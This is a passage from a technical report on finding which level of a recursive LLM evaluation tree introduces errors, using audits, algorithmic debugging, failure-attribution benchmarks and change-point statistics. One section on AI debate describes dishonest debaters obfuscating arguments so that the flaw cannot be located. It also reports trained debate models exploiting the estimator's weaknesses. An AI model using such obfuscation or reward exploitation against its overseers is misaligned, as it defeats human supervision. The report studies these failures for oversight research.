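so the logarithm of the share of right verdicts should fall along a straight line as k rises. In the example, the shares should be 96%, 50%, 26% and 14% for k = 0 to 3. If about half of the parents with two wrong children are right, the second error apparently does no extra harm, perhaps because both children made the same mistake. A parent that takes a majority vote among three children would break the formula in a different way, since it would survive one wrong child but not two.

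The two kinds of failure can produce the same raw disagreement rate, but grouping by k separates them. In the faultless five-level tree with ρ = 0.5, the rate at depth 1 is 14.7%. It rises to 24.0% if λ at that depth increases from 2% to 12.7%, and also if λ stays at 2% but ρ increases from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Wrong children (k) | Share of depth-1 judgments | Wrong verdicts if λ = 12.7%, ρ = 0.5 | Wrong verdicts if λ = 2%, ρ = 0.9 |
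|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 22% | 56.4% | 90.2% |
| 2 | 2% | 78.2% | 99.0% |

In an audit of 100 such judgments, the expert would expect to find about ten errors among those with correct children in the first case, and one or two in the second. Among the roughly 22 judgments with one wrong child, the expert would expect to find about 13 errors in the first case and 20 in the second. An operator could then decide whether to improve the chapter step's reasoning or have it check the claim verdicts more often.

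Estimates of λ are uncertain near the root, where few judgments have only correct children, and estimates of ρ are uncertain just above the leaves, where few judgments have any wrong children. In the tree with the fault at depth 3, only 6% of the judgments at that depth have a wrong child. An auditor could get more data on ρ by replacing a correct child report with a wrong one and rerunning the parent, but planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones.

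### When the expert misses a wrong child

All of these estimates depend on the expert's check of the children. If the expert misses a wrong child, a filtering audit keeps its parent and counts any resulting error as the parent's own. Suppose the expert misses a share m of child errors at random. Among the children that the expert accepts, the share that are in fact wrong is

$$
q=\frac{m\,e_{d+1}}{1-(1-m)\,e_{d+1}},
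$$

where e_{d+1} is the raw disagreement rate among the children. The audit then gives an estimate of 1 − (1 − λ)(1 − ρq)^b instead of λ. The table applies this to the tree with the fault at depth 3, assuming that the expert makes no mistakes about the parents.

| Depth | True λ | Estimate if the expert misses 10% of child errors | Estimate if the expert misses 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 12.3% | 12.8% |
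| 2 | 2% | 4.5% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 2% | 6.0% | 13.0% |
| 0 (root) | 2% | 8.1% | 18.4% |

The bias grows toward the root because more of the children there are wrong, so the expert has more errors to miss. At a 10% miss rate, the fault at depth 3 still stands out, although the root appears to have four times its true local error rate. At 30%, the root appears to be the worst level, and depth 1 appears slightly worse than depth 3.

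Miss rates that high are realistic for difficult material. The specialists Huang and colleagues tested were 60.8% accurate when working alone, so they must have missed roughly a quarter to a half of the planted errors.

Substitution reduces the bias a little. When the expert misses 10% of child errors, the estimate at the root is 6.5% instead of 8.1%. An auditor can also plant known errors among the children, measure the expert's miss rate and correct for it with the formula above.

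Rejecting a correct child judgment does less harm in a filtering audit. The auditor loses a usable parent, but the estimate stays unbiased if the mistakes are random. When the auditor groups judgments by k, the same mistake moves a parent whose children are all correct into the group with one wrong child, which makes ρ look too low. Wrongly rejecting a parent's verdict directly raises the estimate of λ.

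### Splitting, solving and merging

Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, came close to measuring local error rates in a recursive system, though their system solves problems instead of judging answers. They gave Meta's open-weight language model Llama 3 70B lists of 5 to 90 words and asked it to join the letters at a given position in each word. The model split each long list into shorter ones, solved the short lists directly and merged the answers. The researchers measured its accuracy at splitting, solving and merging, as well as on the final answer, using 100 problems for each list length.

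They ran the test with two kinds of prompts. One included worked examples of the same task, and the other included only examples of different tasks. The table shows some of the results.

| Examples in the prompt | Words in list | Splitting | Solving short lists | Merging | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks | 20 | 100% | 92% | 96% | 71% |
| Different tasks | 90 | 100% | 90% | 81% | 11% |
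| Same task | 70 | 100% | 98% | 96% | 84% |
| Same task | 90 | 94% | 87% | 94% | 45% |

With examples of different tasks, merging deteriorated most as the lists grew. With examples of the same task, the drop between 70 and 90 words came mainly from solving the short lists, and partly from splitting. Final accuracy fell sharply in both cases, so one could not have told from it which operation to repair. A longer list also involves more operations, so final accuracy would have fallen somewhat even if each operation had stayed as reliable as before.

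The merging figures appear to measure whether the model combined its inputs correctly, even when those inputs were wrong. With examples of different tasks and lists of ten words, merging was 99% accurate but only 85% of the final answers were right. The model made only four calls per problem, and the last merge produces the final answer, so merges could not have averaged 99% if the researchers had marked them against the true answer.

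Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also give a formula for final accuracy, which multiplies the accuracies of splitting, merging and solving every part. This amounts to assuming ρ = 1, since it treats the whole answer as wrong if any part is wrong. Each problem takes four calls, which suggests one to split the list, two to solve the shorter lists and one to merge the results. If so, the formula predicts 90% accuracy for five-word lists and 86% for ten-word lists, close to the observed 93% and 85%.

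However, the merge prompt allows the model to fix any mistakes it finds in the partial answers. In one example, the model split a problem badly and left a part without the data needed to solve it. The merge step, which had access to the original problem, still gave the right answer. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues note that in such cases the merge no longer depends on the accuracy of the parts. The product formula does not account for this. Comparing merges that received correct parts with merges that received wrong ones would show how often it happens.

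### Labelling inherited errors

Some recent benchmarks ask annotators to mark whether an error came from an earlier step. In *LongDS-Bench*, Xu and colleagues call a response a *cascade error* if it is locally correct but fails because earlier results in the task were wrong. OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, labelled 3,207 incorrect responses using the reference solutions and the tested agents' code. People who relabelled 200 cases without seeing Codex's labels agreed with it on 81.5%. Agreement was 89% in another sample of 200, where reviewers saw the label and its supporting evidence before judging whether the label was appropriate.

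Each failure gets one primary label, which makes causes easy to count. But a response can contain both an inherited error and a new one, and the label records only one of them. The cascade errors therefore cannot be used to estimate ρ, which also requires the cases where an agent received a wrong result and still answered correctly.

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, faced the same problem with models that reason about audio clips. Their benchmark contains 3,872 chains of reasoning with 23,497 steps in total, and 41% of the steps are wrong. Under their rules, a step after an error is wrong if it makes a new error, treats the earlier error as fact or otherwise continues the faulty reasoning. A step that merely restates the situation is still correct. Where possible, they give an inherited error the same type as the original. If a model reports a dog bark that isn't in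 the clip and later uses it to choose an answer, both steps count as errors about whether a sound exists.

This makes it easier to see what kind of mistake came first, but the totals depend on how far each mistake spreads as well as how often it occurs. Errors about whether a sound or speaker is present make up 32% of all wrong steps. They may be the most common original mistake, or they may affect more later steps.

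The two language models that produced the initial labels were also told to count a false statement as an error only if a later step relies on it to reach the answer or it appears in the answer itself. That makes sense for a benchmark about errors that matter, but it would distort an estimate of ρ. Excluding mistakes that later steps ignored would make errors appear to spread more often than they do. An auditor should decide whether a child is wrong before looking at what the parent did with it.

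For each judgment in an evaluation tree, the expert could assess separately whether it is right and whether it follows from the children's reports. Different combinations of answers have different likely causes.

| | Follows from the reports | Does not follow from the reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | Sound judgment | The parent caught a bad report, or two errors cancelled |
| **Wrong** | Inherited error, or a gap in how the task was divided | New error, possibly alongside an inherited one |

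When a wrong verdict follows from the children's reports, either a child is wrong or the task division left something out. Checking the children separates these two causes.

### Graded scores and control charts

Many evaluators give graded scores, and counting wrong children is too crude for these. Industrial quality control has a similar problem in multistage production, where a part may leave a stage in poor condition only because it arrived that way. Engineers use *cause-selecting charts* to judge a stage's output after adjusting for its input.

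The basic method is regression. While the process is working well, the engineer records how a stage's output y varies with its input x and fits a line, ŷ = a + cx. For each later item, the engineer charts the residual y − ŷ, the part of the output that the input does not explain. A residual outside the usual range suggests a fault in the stage itself.

In an audit, x could be the average error in the child scores (here, claims) and y the error in the parent score (here, a chapter), both measured against an expert. Suppose the fitted line is ŷ = 0.6x and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the claim scores are 2 points too high on average and the chapter score is 1.5 points too high, the line predicts a chapter error of 1.2 points. The residual is only 0.3, so the chapter step looks normal. If the claim scores are only 0.2 points too high on average but the chapter score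 is 2 points too high, the residual is about 1.9, which is more than three standard deviations, so the chapter step probably has a fault.

A residual chart can also react when a stage becomes more sensitive to bad inputs, but it does not distinguish this from an increase in the stage's own errors. Ayad and Sibanda (2020), in *Monitoring of process and risk-adjusted medical outcomes using a multi-stage MEWMA chart*, monitor the regression coefficients instead. They apply their method to childbirth, using four yes-or-no outcomes, which are a prolonged first stage of labour, a prolonged second stage, a severe tear and heavy bleeding. For each outcome v, they use a logistic regression,

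$$
\log\frac{\mu_v}{1-\mu_v}=\alpha_v+\mathbf{x}_v'\boldsymbol{\beta}_v+\mathbf{y}_{pa(v)}'\boldsymbol{\gamma}_v+\mathbf{z}_v'\boldsymbol{\delta}_v ,
$$

where μ is the probability of the outcome. The terms on the right cover a base rate, medical procedures such as inducing labour, relevant earlier outcomes, and patient risks such as a first birth. With the hospital data they used, a severe tear multiplied the odds of heavy bleeding by about 3.5, after adjusting for the other factors in the model.

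In an evaluation tree, the base rate α would correspond to λ, the coefficients γ on earlier outcomes to ρ, and the patient risks to features of a case that make it hard to judge. But the logistic model combines errors differently from the earlier formula. In the earlier example, both models fit a 4% rate of wrong verdicts when no children are wrong and a 50% rate when one is. When two are wrong, the earlier formula predicts 74%, while a logistic model with the same effect for each wrong child predicts 96%. The auditor would have to check which model fits.

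For each new patient, Ayad and Sibanda compare the actual outcomes with the predicted probabilities. If tears start to cause heavy bleeding more often, the unexpected cases accumulate in the coefficient that links the two. Their chart combines these deviations across all the coefficients, gives more weight to recent patients, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. They set the limit so that a stable process would raise a false alarm after 200 patients on average. The calculations for the four outcomes are mathematically separate, so a hospital could also monitor the coefficients for one stage on their own.

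The method needs a baseline from a period when the process was working well, and enough cases to estimate every coefficient. Ayad and Sibanda based their simulations on a maternity unit with about 6,400 deliveries a year and used 500 simulated patients to fit each model. The hospital records these outcomes anyway, but an auditor using 500 judgments with three child judgments each would need 2,000 expert checks for a single level.

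## Tracing one wrong verdict to its source, and pooling sources by depth

Checking thousands of judgments to measure one level often takes too much work. An operator who already knows that some verdicts are wrong can instead trace each one down the tree to the judgment where the error began. Ehud Shapiro proposed a systematic way to do this for computer programs in 1982, called *algorithmic debugging*. Each trace ends at one source node, and with enough traces the operator can compare how many errors begin at each level. The raw counts are misleading, though, because some levels contain more judgments than others and errors deep in the tree hide errors above them.

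### Why every wrong verdict has a source

*A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging* (Caballero, Riesco and Silva, 2017) describes the method in general terms. When a program gives a wrong result, the debugger repeats the computation and records it as a tree. Each node holds the result of one step, and its children hold the results that step used. The debugger then asks someone who knows what the program should do, usually the programmer, whether particular results are right. The search ends at a source node, which is a wrong result whose children are all right. The debugging literature calls this a *buggy node*.

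Every finite tree with a wrong root contains at least one source node, which a search from the root will find. If all the root's children are right, the root is a source. Otherwise, the search moves to a wrong child and repeats the check. Each move goes one level deeper, so the search must reach a source, at the latest at a leaf.

Similar reasoning lets the expert ignore much of the tree. If a judgment is wrong, the expert can search only the subtree that starts at it, since any source there is also a source in the full tree. If a judgment is right, the expert can remove it and everything below it. The remaining tree still has a wrong root, so it still contains a source. Removing the judgment can't create a false source either, because the judgment was right.

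In debugging, a source node is assumed to show that the code behind that step is incorrect, and Caballero and colleagues note that the designers of each debugger have to justify this assumption. The assumption fails for a language model that judges chapters correctly 98% of the time. One source node shows only that the model misjudged one chapter, which a step that works well will also do sometimes. The operator needs many traces to tell whether a level makes too many mistakes.

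### How many questions the expert has to answer

In the bus report, the expert knows that the overall verdict is wrong and wants to find out why. *Top-down search* checks the children of a wrong verdict one at a time and moves to the first wrong one. Suppose the expert checks the chapters in the order cost, range, charging and emissions. The cost verdict is right and the range verdict is wrong, so the expert moves on to the claims about range. If the winter claim comes third, the expert finds two right verdicts and then the wrong one. That verdict is a leaf, so the search ends after five checks. The search would take at most nine checks, while checking every judgment below the root would take 24.

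In *divide-and-query*, another of Shapiro's strategies, the expert checks the judgment whose subtree holds as close as possible to half of the remaining judgments. In the bus report, a chapter and its claims make up six of the 25 judgments, which is closer to half than a single claim, so the expert again starts with the chapters and then goes through the claims one by one.

The strategy helps much more in a long, narrow tree. Suppose an evaluator checks a calculation in a chain of 16 judgments, each based on the one before, and the last one is wrong. Top-down search works back one judgment at a time and may need 15 questions. Divide-and-query starts at the middle of the chain, halves what remains with each question, and finds a source in four.

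Insa and Silva (2011), in *Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)*, compared 11 search strategies on the trees of 28 programs. They treated each node in turn as the buggy one and counted the questions each strategy needed to find it. For four of the strategies, the table gives the average share of nodes questioned and the approximate number of questions for two of the programs.

| Strategy | Average share of nodes | Program with 228 nodes | Program with 4,619 nodes |
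|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-query, as improved by Insa and Silva | 13.3% | 8 | 12 |
| Divide-and-query, Shapiro's version | 14.6% | 8 | 13 |
| Top-down search | 21.0% | 65 | 21 |
| Bottom-up, from the leaves | 51.2% | 115 | 2,310 |

The averages are high because tiny programs, including one with five nodes, count as much as large ones. In large trees, both versions of divide-and-query needed very few questions, and the difference between them was small. Top-down search usually did reasonably well too. In the invented tree with 121 judgments, it would never need more than 12 questions, three at each of four levels.

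These tests assumed a single bug, an expert who never errs and equal effort for every question. In an evaluation tree, verdicts near the root take longer to check, and the expert does make mistakes. A mistake does more damage in a trace than in a random audit, because each answer decides where the search goes next. If the expert gets one question in ten wrong, a trace of five questions is free of mistakes only 59% of the time.

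### From sources to error rates

Suppose an expert checks all 121 judgments in many copies of the invented five-level tree, with ρ = 0.5 and the fault at depth 3. The table gives the expected number of source nodes per tree.

| Depth | Judgments | Judgments with all children right | Source nodes | Source nodes per judgment with all children right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (leaves) | 81 | 81 | 1.62 | 2% |
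| 3 | 27 | 25.4 | 3.05 | 12% |
| 2 | 9 | 5.6 | 0.11 | 2% |
| 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.03 | 2% |
| 0 (root) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.007 | 2% |

The leaves produce about 14 times as many source nodes as depth 2, although both have a local error rate of 2%. Most of the difference is because there are more judgments at the leaves. The rest is because only 62% of the judgments at depth 2 have no wrong children, and a judgment with a wrong child cannot be a source node, however badly the evaluator reasoned. Dividing the number of source nodes at each depth by the number of judgments there with no wrong children corrects for both effects and gives the local error rate, λ.

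Top-down traces are much cheaper than full audits, but they need a different correction because they start only from wrong roots. Under the assumptions of the earlier recursion, the traces would end at these depths:

| Depth where the trace ends | No fault | Fault at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (leaves) | 42% | 20% |
| 3 | 26% | 70% |
| 2 | 16% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 0 (root) | 6% | 2% |

Comparing the two columns makes the fault clear. An operator with only the first column might conclude that the leaf checks were failing, even though every level has the same local error rate.

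To correct for this, let s_d be the share of wrong verdicts at depth d that turn out to be source nodes when a trace reaches them. Let a_d be the share of all judgments at that depth whose children are all right. There are two ways to write the probability that a randomly chosen judgment at depth d is a source node. It is the probability that the judgment is wrong times the share of wrong judgments that are sources, e_d·s_d. It is also the probability that all its children are right times the local error rate, a_d·λ_d. Therefore

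$$
\lambda_d=\frac{s_d\,e_d}{a_d}.
$$

At depth 2 in the faulty tree, 5.7% of the wrong verdicts that traces reach are sources, the raw disagreement rate is 22.0%, and 62.3% of judgments have only correct children. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 2.0%, the true value. At depth 3, the figures are 77.3%, 14.6% and 94.1%, which give 12.0%.

Both e_d and a_d must come from randomly chosen judgments, since traces include too many wrong ones. If siblings err independently, a_d is (1 − e_{d+1})^b, and the operator needs only the raw disagreement rates and the traces. The traces provide information that the raw rates lack, so the operator can also solve for ρ.

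The formula also assumes that the wrong verdicts a trace reaches are typical of wrong verdicts at that depth, which may not be true. Serious mistakes probably propagate further up the tree than marginal ones, so traces from wrong roots will tend to reach the serious ones.

### How one fault hides another

When a chapter contains both a wrong claim verdict and a bad inference, the trace moves down to the claim and never records the inference. A fault deep in the tree can therefore make one near the root almost invisible.

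Suppose the root in the invented tree also has a local error rate of 12%, the same as depth 3. Only about 8% of the traces would end at the root, against 65% at depth 3. If the operator then repaired depth 3, cutting its local error rate to 2%, the root's share of the traces would rise to 25%. The correction above accounts for this on average, but it can't make up for a lack of data, and before the repair only a third of all roots have no wrong children.

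Programmers handle this by repairing one bug and running the program again. According to Caballero and colleagues, debuggers usually stop at the first buggy node because several such nodes often share one bug and every further question takes the programmer's time. An operator can do the same with an evaluator, repairing the deepest failing level first and then collecting new traces.

The order of the questions also matters when a tree has several sources. Suppose the evaluator overlooks the season in the winter claim and, separately, draws the wrong conclusion about emissions from five correct claim verdicts. An expert who reads the chapters from first to last will reach the range chapter before the emissions chapter and record a source at depth 2, while one who starts with the last chapter will record a source at depth 1. Choosing the children in random order at least keeps the recorded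 depth from depending on how the report is laid out.

Divide-and-query is riskier for pooling, even though it needs fewer questions. It can jump to a wrong judgment in the middle of the tree whose error never reached the root, because a later judgment caught it. Top-down search only follows unbroken paths of wrong verdicts. (It can still enter a wrong child that did no harm to its parent, so even a top-down trace doesn't prove what caused the wrong verdict at the root.)

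In Insa and Silva's version, the programmer can also give more weight to steps that seem more likely to contain the bug, which saves questions when the suspicion is right. But an auditor who searches a suspect level first will find more sources there, so the pooled counts will partly reflect the suspicion.

### Decisive errors in agent runs

Researchers who study AI agents work on a related problem called *failure attribution*, which is finding the agent and the step that caused a team of agents to fail at a task. They usually look for the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

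A decisive error can occur at a node that is not a source. Suppose the consultant's report is sound, but the evaluator wrongly rejects one claim about cost and one about range. Each mistake makes the evaluator fail a different chapter, and one failed chapter is enough to fail the report. The two rejected claims are the source nodes, but correcting the verdict on either one leaves the other chapter failed, so the report still fails. The only single correction that fixes the final verdict is to change that verdict directly. Read literally, the definition therefore puts the decisive error at the root, which is not a source. Counting decisive errors by depth would make the final step look worse as errors elsewhere became more common.

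The best-known benchmark for failure attribution is Who&When, published in 2025, which contains 184 logs of failed runs. Of these, 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents, and 126 come from teams that a program assembled. The tasks involve web research and other general assistance. Experts discussed each log over several rounds until they agreed on the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason for the failure.

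*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called EMFA and tests it on these logs. A language model first works out which steps used information from which earlier steps. EMFA then follows these links back from the failure, and the model marks where a mistake first appeared, where later steps repeated it and where a step corrected it. The model separately looks for loops where the agents kept trying the same thing without progress. This produces up to four candidate steps, and the model judges whether correcting each one would have rescued the run.

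EMFA named the right step in 32.8% of the hand-designed team's logs and 50.0% of the other logs. Random guessing scores 4.2% and 19.1%. The best of the ten methods that Liao and colleagues compared it with scored 29.3% and 45.6%. The hand-designed set has only 58 logs, so the improvement there is about two logs. Most of the method's success seems to come from following the links between steps, since accuracy fell to 1.7% and 13.5% when the researchers removed that part.

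The last stage of EMFA uses the model to predict what would have happened, without rerunning anything. The benchmark's labels likewise rely on the experts' opinions. A high score therefore shows agreement with expert judgment, and nobody has confirmed that correcting the named steps would make the runs succeed.

Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, use the same definition but also let a model reason about the correction without carrying it out. They argue that reruns can be unstable because changing one step also changes later prompts, web search results and how agents coordinate. Reruns should be more stable in an evaluation tree, because after an auditor corrects one claim verdict, only the chapter and report verdicts need rerunning and all the others stay fixed. A substitution audit can therefore test a suspected source directly.

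### When a later step should have caught the error

Suppose the chapter step is explicitly instructed to check whether range figures come from winter tests. The evaluator misreads the claim, and the chapter step then skips its check. The claim verdict is the source node, but many operators would want to repair the chapter step.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this view in their benchmark, TraceElephant. They place the failure at the earliest step after which the run can no longer succeed. If one agent invents a fact that a verifier is supposed to catch, the run can still succeed until the verifier misses it, so the annotators blame the verifier.

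This rule detects a kind of fault that counting source nodes misses. In the earlier example, where the propagation probability at depth 1 rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected number of source nodes at depth 1 and deeper would not change. Depth 1 makes no more new errors than before, so pooled traces would not reveal the fault. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, an auditor would blame depth 1 more often, provided that depth 1's instructions included checking the reports it received. Dividing the number of missed catches by the number of wrong reports the level received would give a rate close to ρ. An operator who wants to detect both kinds of failing level should record both the source node and the first step that should have caught the error.

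TraceElephant records the inputs and outputs of each step in 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Who&When records only outputs, and Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of its cases, developers could not reliably find the cause from the logs. One language-model method found the right step in 30% of TraceElephant's runs when given the full record, but in only 17% when given outputs alone. Letting it rerun steps and test its guesses raised the average from 30.3% to 33.3%. An operator who plans to trace errors in an evaluator should therefore store the inputs to each judgment as well as the result.

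Even experts had trouble agreeing on the exact step. In the first round, before any discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Automated tracing was also less accurate for errors early in a run. In Magentic-One runs, it found the right step for 52% of failures in the last third but only 8% in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that early planning mistakes often become visible only after much later steps fail. If an operator used such a method to trace errors in bulk, the pooled counts would depend as much on where the method works well as on where the errors began.

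### Dividing a tax decision among more workers

A study of value-added tax (VAT) shows how the division of work can change where errors start. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, gave language models 40 invented sales, many of them across borders. For each sale, the models had to classify the goods or services, determine which country's rules applied, look up the tax rate, check for exemptions and decide whether the supplier or the customer had to account for the tax. The last decision used the other four. Fixed rules supplied the correct answer at every step, so no expert had to judge the results.

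Santos kept the tasks, tools and model the same but divided the five decisions among one, two, three or five workers. Each version handled every case five times, for 200 runs in total. For each wrong run, Santos recorded the earliest wrong decision. This report calculates the last column below from the study's counts, dividing the number of errors that began at the final decision by the number of runs with no earlier recorded failure.

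| Workers | Wrong runs | First error in choosing the country | First error in the rate | First error in the final decision | Error rate of the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 23 | 0 | 33 | 19% |
| 2 | 34 | 0 | 15 | 19 | 10% |
| 3 | 34 | 7 | 10 | 17 | 9% |
| 5 | 46 | 6 | 1 | 39 | 20% |

The share of wrong runs that first went wrong at the final decision rose from 59% with one worker to 85% with five. Santos concludes that dividing the work more finely moved the errors to the final step, where a worker with a narrow role has to reconcile everyone else's results.

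The final decision was wrong about as often with one worker (19%) as with five (20%), so most of the shift between those two versions came from fewer mistakes about which country's rules applied. But a separate worker for the final decision was wrong about twice as often as the worker in the two- and three-worker versions who handled the rate, the exemptions and the final decision together. That suggests keeping closely related judgments in one step, though the evidence is weak. The 200 runs cover only 40 cases, and none of Santos's four planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

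Santos also replaced one correct record with a false one in the right format. Accuracy fell in every version, most sharply where the work was most divided. Workers with narrow tasks may be worse at noticing bad reports, in which case finer division would also raise ρ.

### When nobody can find the flawed step

All of these methods assume that someone can recognise a wrong judgment by inspecting it. This assumption fails in an *obfuscated argument*, where both sides may know that the conclusion is false but nobody can say which step is wrong.

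For example, mathematicians can prove that some very large numbers are not prime without finding any of their factors. Suppose such a number is not divisible by 2 or 5, and an evaluator wrongly calls it prime based on two claims: that it has no smaller prime factor ending in 1 or 3, and that it has none ending in 7 or 9. At least one claim must be false, but identifying it might require factoring the number, which could take too long to be practical.

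The tree still contains a source node, as the proof guarantees, but the expert can't reach it. Many debuggers let the programmer answer "don't know" and move on to another node, which doesn't help if the answer is "don't know" at every node. If the expert instead accepts both claims because neither looks wrong, the trace stops at the parent and records a source there. In a pooled audit, obfuscated errors deep in a tree would thus make the levels above them look faulty.

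The problem first drew attention in AI debate, a proposed method of supervision in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a person judges. The debaters break a hard question into smaller ones until they reach one that the judge can settle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, point out that a dishonest debater can split a question so that its opponent cannot locate the flaw, and that this tactic emerged naturally in earlier experiments.

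Their proposed answer, *prover-estimator debate*, gives the two systems different jobs. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain a simplified version:

1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or correct.
4. The chosen subclaim becomes the new claim, and the process repeats until a person can judge the claim directly.

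In each round, the judge also checks whether the new probabilities fit the estimator's earlier probability for the parent claim. The prover gains points if it correctly predicted the direction of the estimator's error and loses points if it predicted the wrong direction. The points at stake at least double each round, so each round outweighs all the earlier ones combined.

The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can assign some doubt to all ten. The prover cannot tell which estimates are wrong, so it predicts no better than a coin toss and its expected reward stays near zero. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can do this with computation comparable to the prover's.

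The same tactic can also defeat an honest argument. A correct ten-step proof fails if the estimator assigns a little doubt to each step. To guarantee that an honest prover wins, the protocol therefore needs *stable* arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims do not much change the conclusion. Independent evidence can make an argument stable. For example, if a claim needs only two of three independent pieces of evidence to be sound, and each is 90% likely to be, the claim has 97% support. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true.

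Beth Barnes, who ran into obfuscated arguments in experiments with human debaters, argued in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that this condition excludes too much. On her reading, the error in a parent claim must be smaller than the largest error among its children, which rules out any proof that needs every step to be right. She said the result should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that split up hard questions. Irving agreed, and replied to a later comment that the prover must also be able to answer its own subclaims correctly.

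Barnes was commenting on an earlier definition of stability, which led to an error in the paper's main theorem. A July 2026 version corrects the error, but her objection to long proofs seems to apply to the new definition too. It would also apply to many evaluation trees. In the invented tree with ρ = 0.5, inherited errors grow on the way up, which is roughly the opposite of stability.

The guarantee against dishonest provers has conditions too. Irving said the estimator must know about as much as the prover, since a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator cannot answer. He acknowledged that systematic bias in the human judge can also break the scheme.

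The first attempt to train models this way failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models, starting with Llama-3.2-1B, to debate questions about long passages of text. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach, and argue that model size is not the whole explanation. However, models this small struggle with long texts anyway. The theory also requires the estimator to play for the opposite of the prover's reward, but here it learned by matching another model's verdicts on subclaims. The failure is therefore weak evidence about how the protocol would work with stronger models.

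Even if the debate worked as intended and stopped a bad verdict from being accepted, an operator could not use it to find the failing level, because the estimator can win without identifying the flawed step.

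## Change-point models over depth

Once a filtering audit has removed inherited errors, the operator has a count of new errors for each level. These counts will differ by chance even if every level has the same local error rate, so the operator needs to decide whether a difference is real and at which level it begins. Statisticians use *change-point models* for this, usually on events ordered in time, such as infections after successive operations, but in an evaluation tree the counts are ordered by depth.

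### Two error rates and a split between them

We number the levels from 1 at the leaves to L at the root, and the expert finds m_i errors in n_i usable audits at level i. In the simplest model, the k deepest levels share a low local error rate, λ_low, and all the levels above them share a higher one, λ_high. Level k + 1 is the *failure point*, the deepest level from which every level up to the root has the raised rate. The rate might rise like this if the evaluator reads original documents at the deepest levels but only summaries further up.

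If the audits are independent of one another (the section on correlated errors drops this assumption), the probability of the observed counts is

$$
L(k,\lambda_{low},\lambda_{high})=\prod_{i\le k}\binom{n_i}{m_i}\lambda_{low}^{m_i}(1-\lambda_{low})^{n_i-m_i}\;\prod_{i>k}\binom{n_i}{m_i}\lambda_{high}^{m_i}(1-\lambda_{high})^{n_i-m_i}.
$$

For a given split k, the best-fitting rates are the pooled shares of errors on each side. The operator computes these for every k from 1 to L − 1 and keeps the split with the highest likelihood.

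The next step is to compare that split with a model in which nothing changes. Let M₁ and N₁ be the errors and audits below the split, M₂ and N₂ those above it, and M and N the totals. The likelihood-ratio statistic is

$$
G_k=2\left[\ell(N_1,M_1)+\ell(N_2,M_2)-\ell(N,M)\right],\qquad \ell(N,M)=M\log\frac{M}{N}+(N-M)\log\frac{N-M}{N}.
$$

A value near zero means that two rates fit the counts barely better than one. According to *Exact change point detection with improved power in small-sample binomial sequences* (Ellenberger, Lausen and Friede, 2020), Hinkley and Hinkley first used this statistic in 1970. Hinkley had already studied the same kind of search in *Problems Associated with Points of Discontinuity* (1969), mainly for normally distributed measurements.

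### An example with six levels

In an invented audit of a six-level tree, an expert checks 100 judgments at each level. Above the leaves, every judgment checked has only correct children. The expert finds 2, 3, 2, 9, 11 and 10 errors, in order from the leaves to the root. The table compares the five possible splits.

| Split after level | Error rate below | Error rate above | Statistic G | Share of profile likelihood | Posterior probability |
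|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (leaves) | 2.0% | 7.0% | 4.6 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 8.0% | 8.1 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 10.0% | 16.3 | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 10.5% | 9.1 | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 5.4% | 10.0% | 2.7 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The best split is between levels 3 and 4, so the failure point is level 4 (depth 2). The local error rate there is about four times the rate at the levels below.

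The fifth column takes the highest likelihood at each split, known as the *profile likelihood*, and rescales the five values to add up to 100%. This quickly shows how clearly one split fits best, but the shares are not true probabilities. They use only the best-fitting rates at each split, as if the operator knew them exactly. They also leave out the possibility that nothing changed, so they would add up to 100% even if every level had the same error rate.

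### A posterior over levels

Smith (1975), in *A Bayesian approach to inference about a change-point*, based the inference on a posterior probability for each possible change point. For audit counts, the operator starts with a prior probability π_k for each split and a beta distribution for each of the two error rates. Averaging the likelihood over all possible rates then gives

$$
P(k\mid \text{data})\;\propto\;\pi_k\,\frac{B(a+M_1,\;b+N_1-M_1)}{B(a,b)}\cdot\frac{B(a+M_2,\;b+N_2-M_2)}{B(a,b)},
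$$

where B is the beta function and a and b describe what the operator expected of the rates before the audit. Setting a = b = 1 treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. With that choice and equal prior probabilities for the five splits, the example gives the last column of the table.

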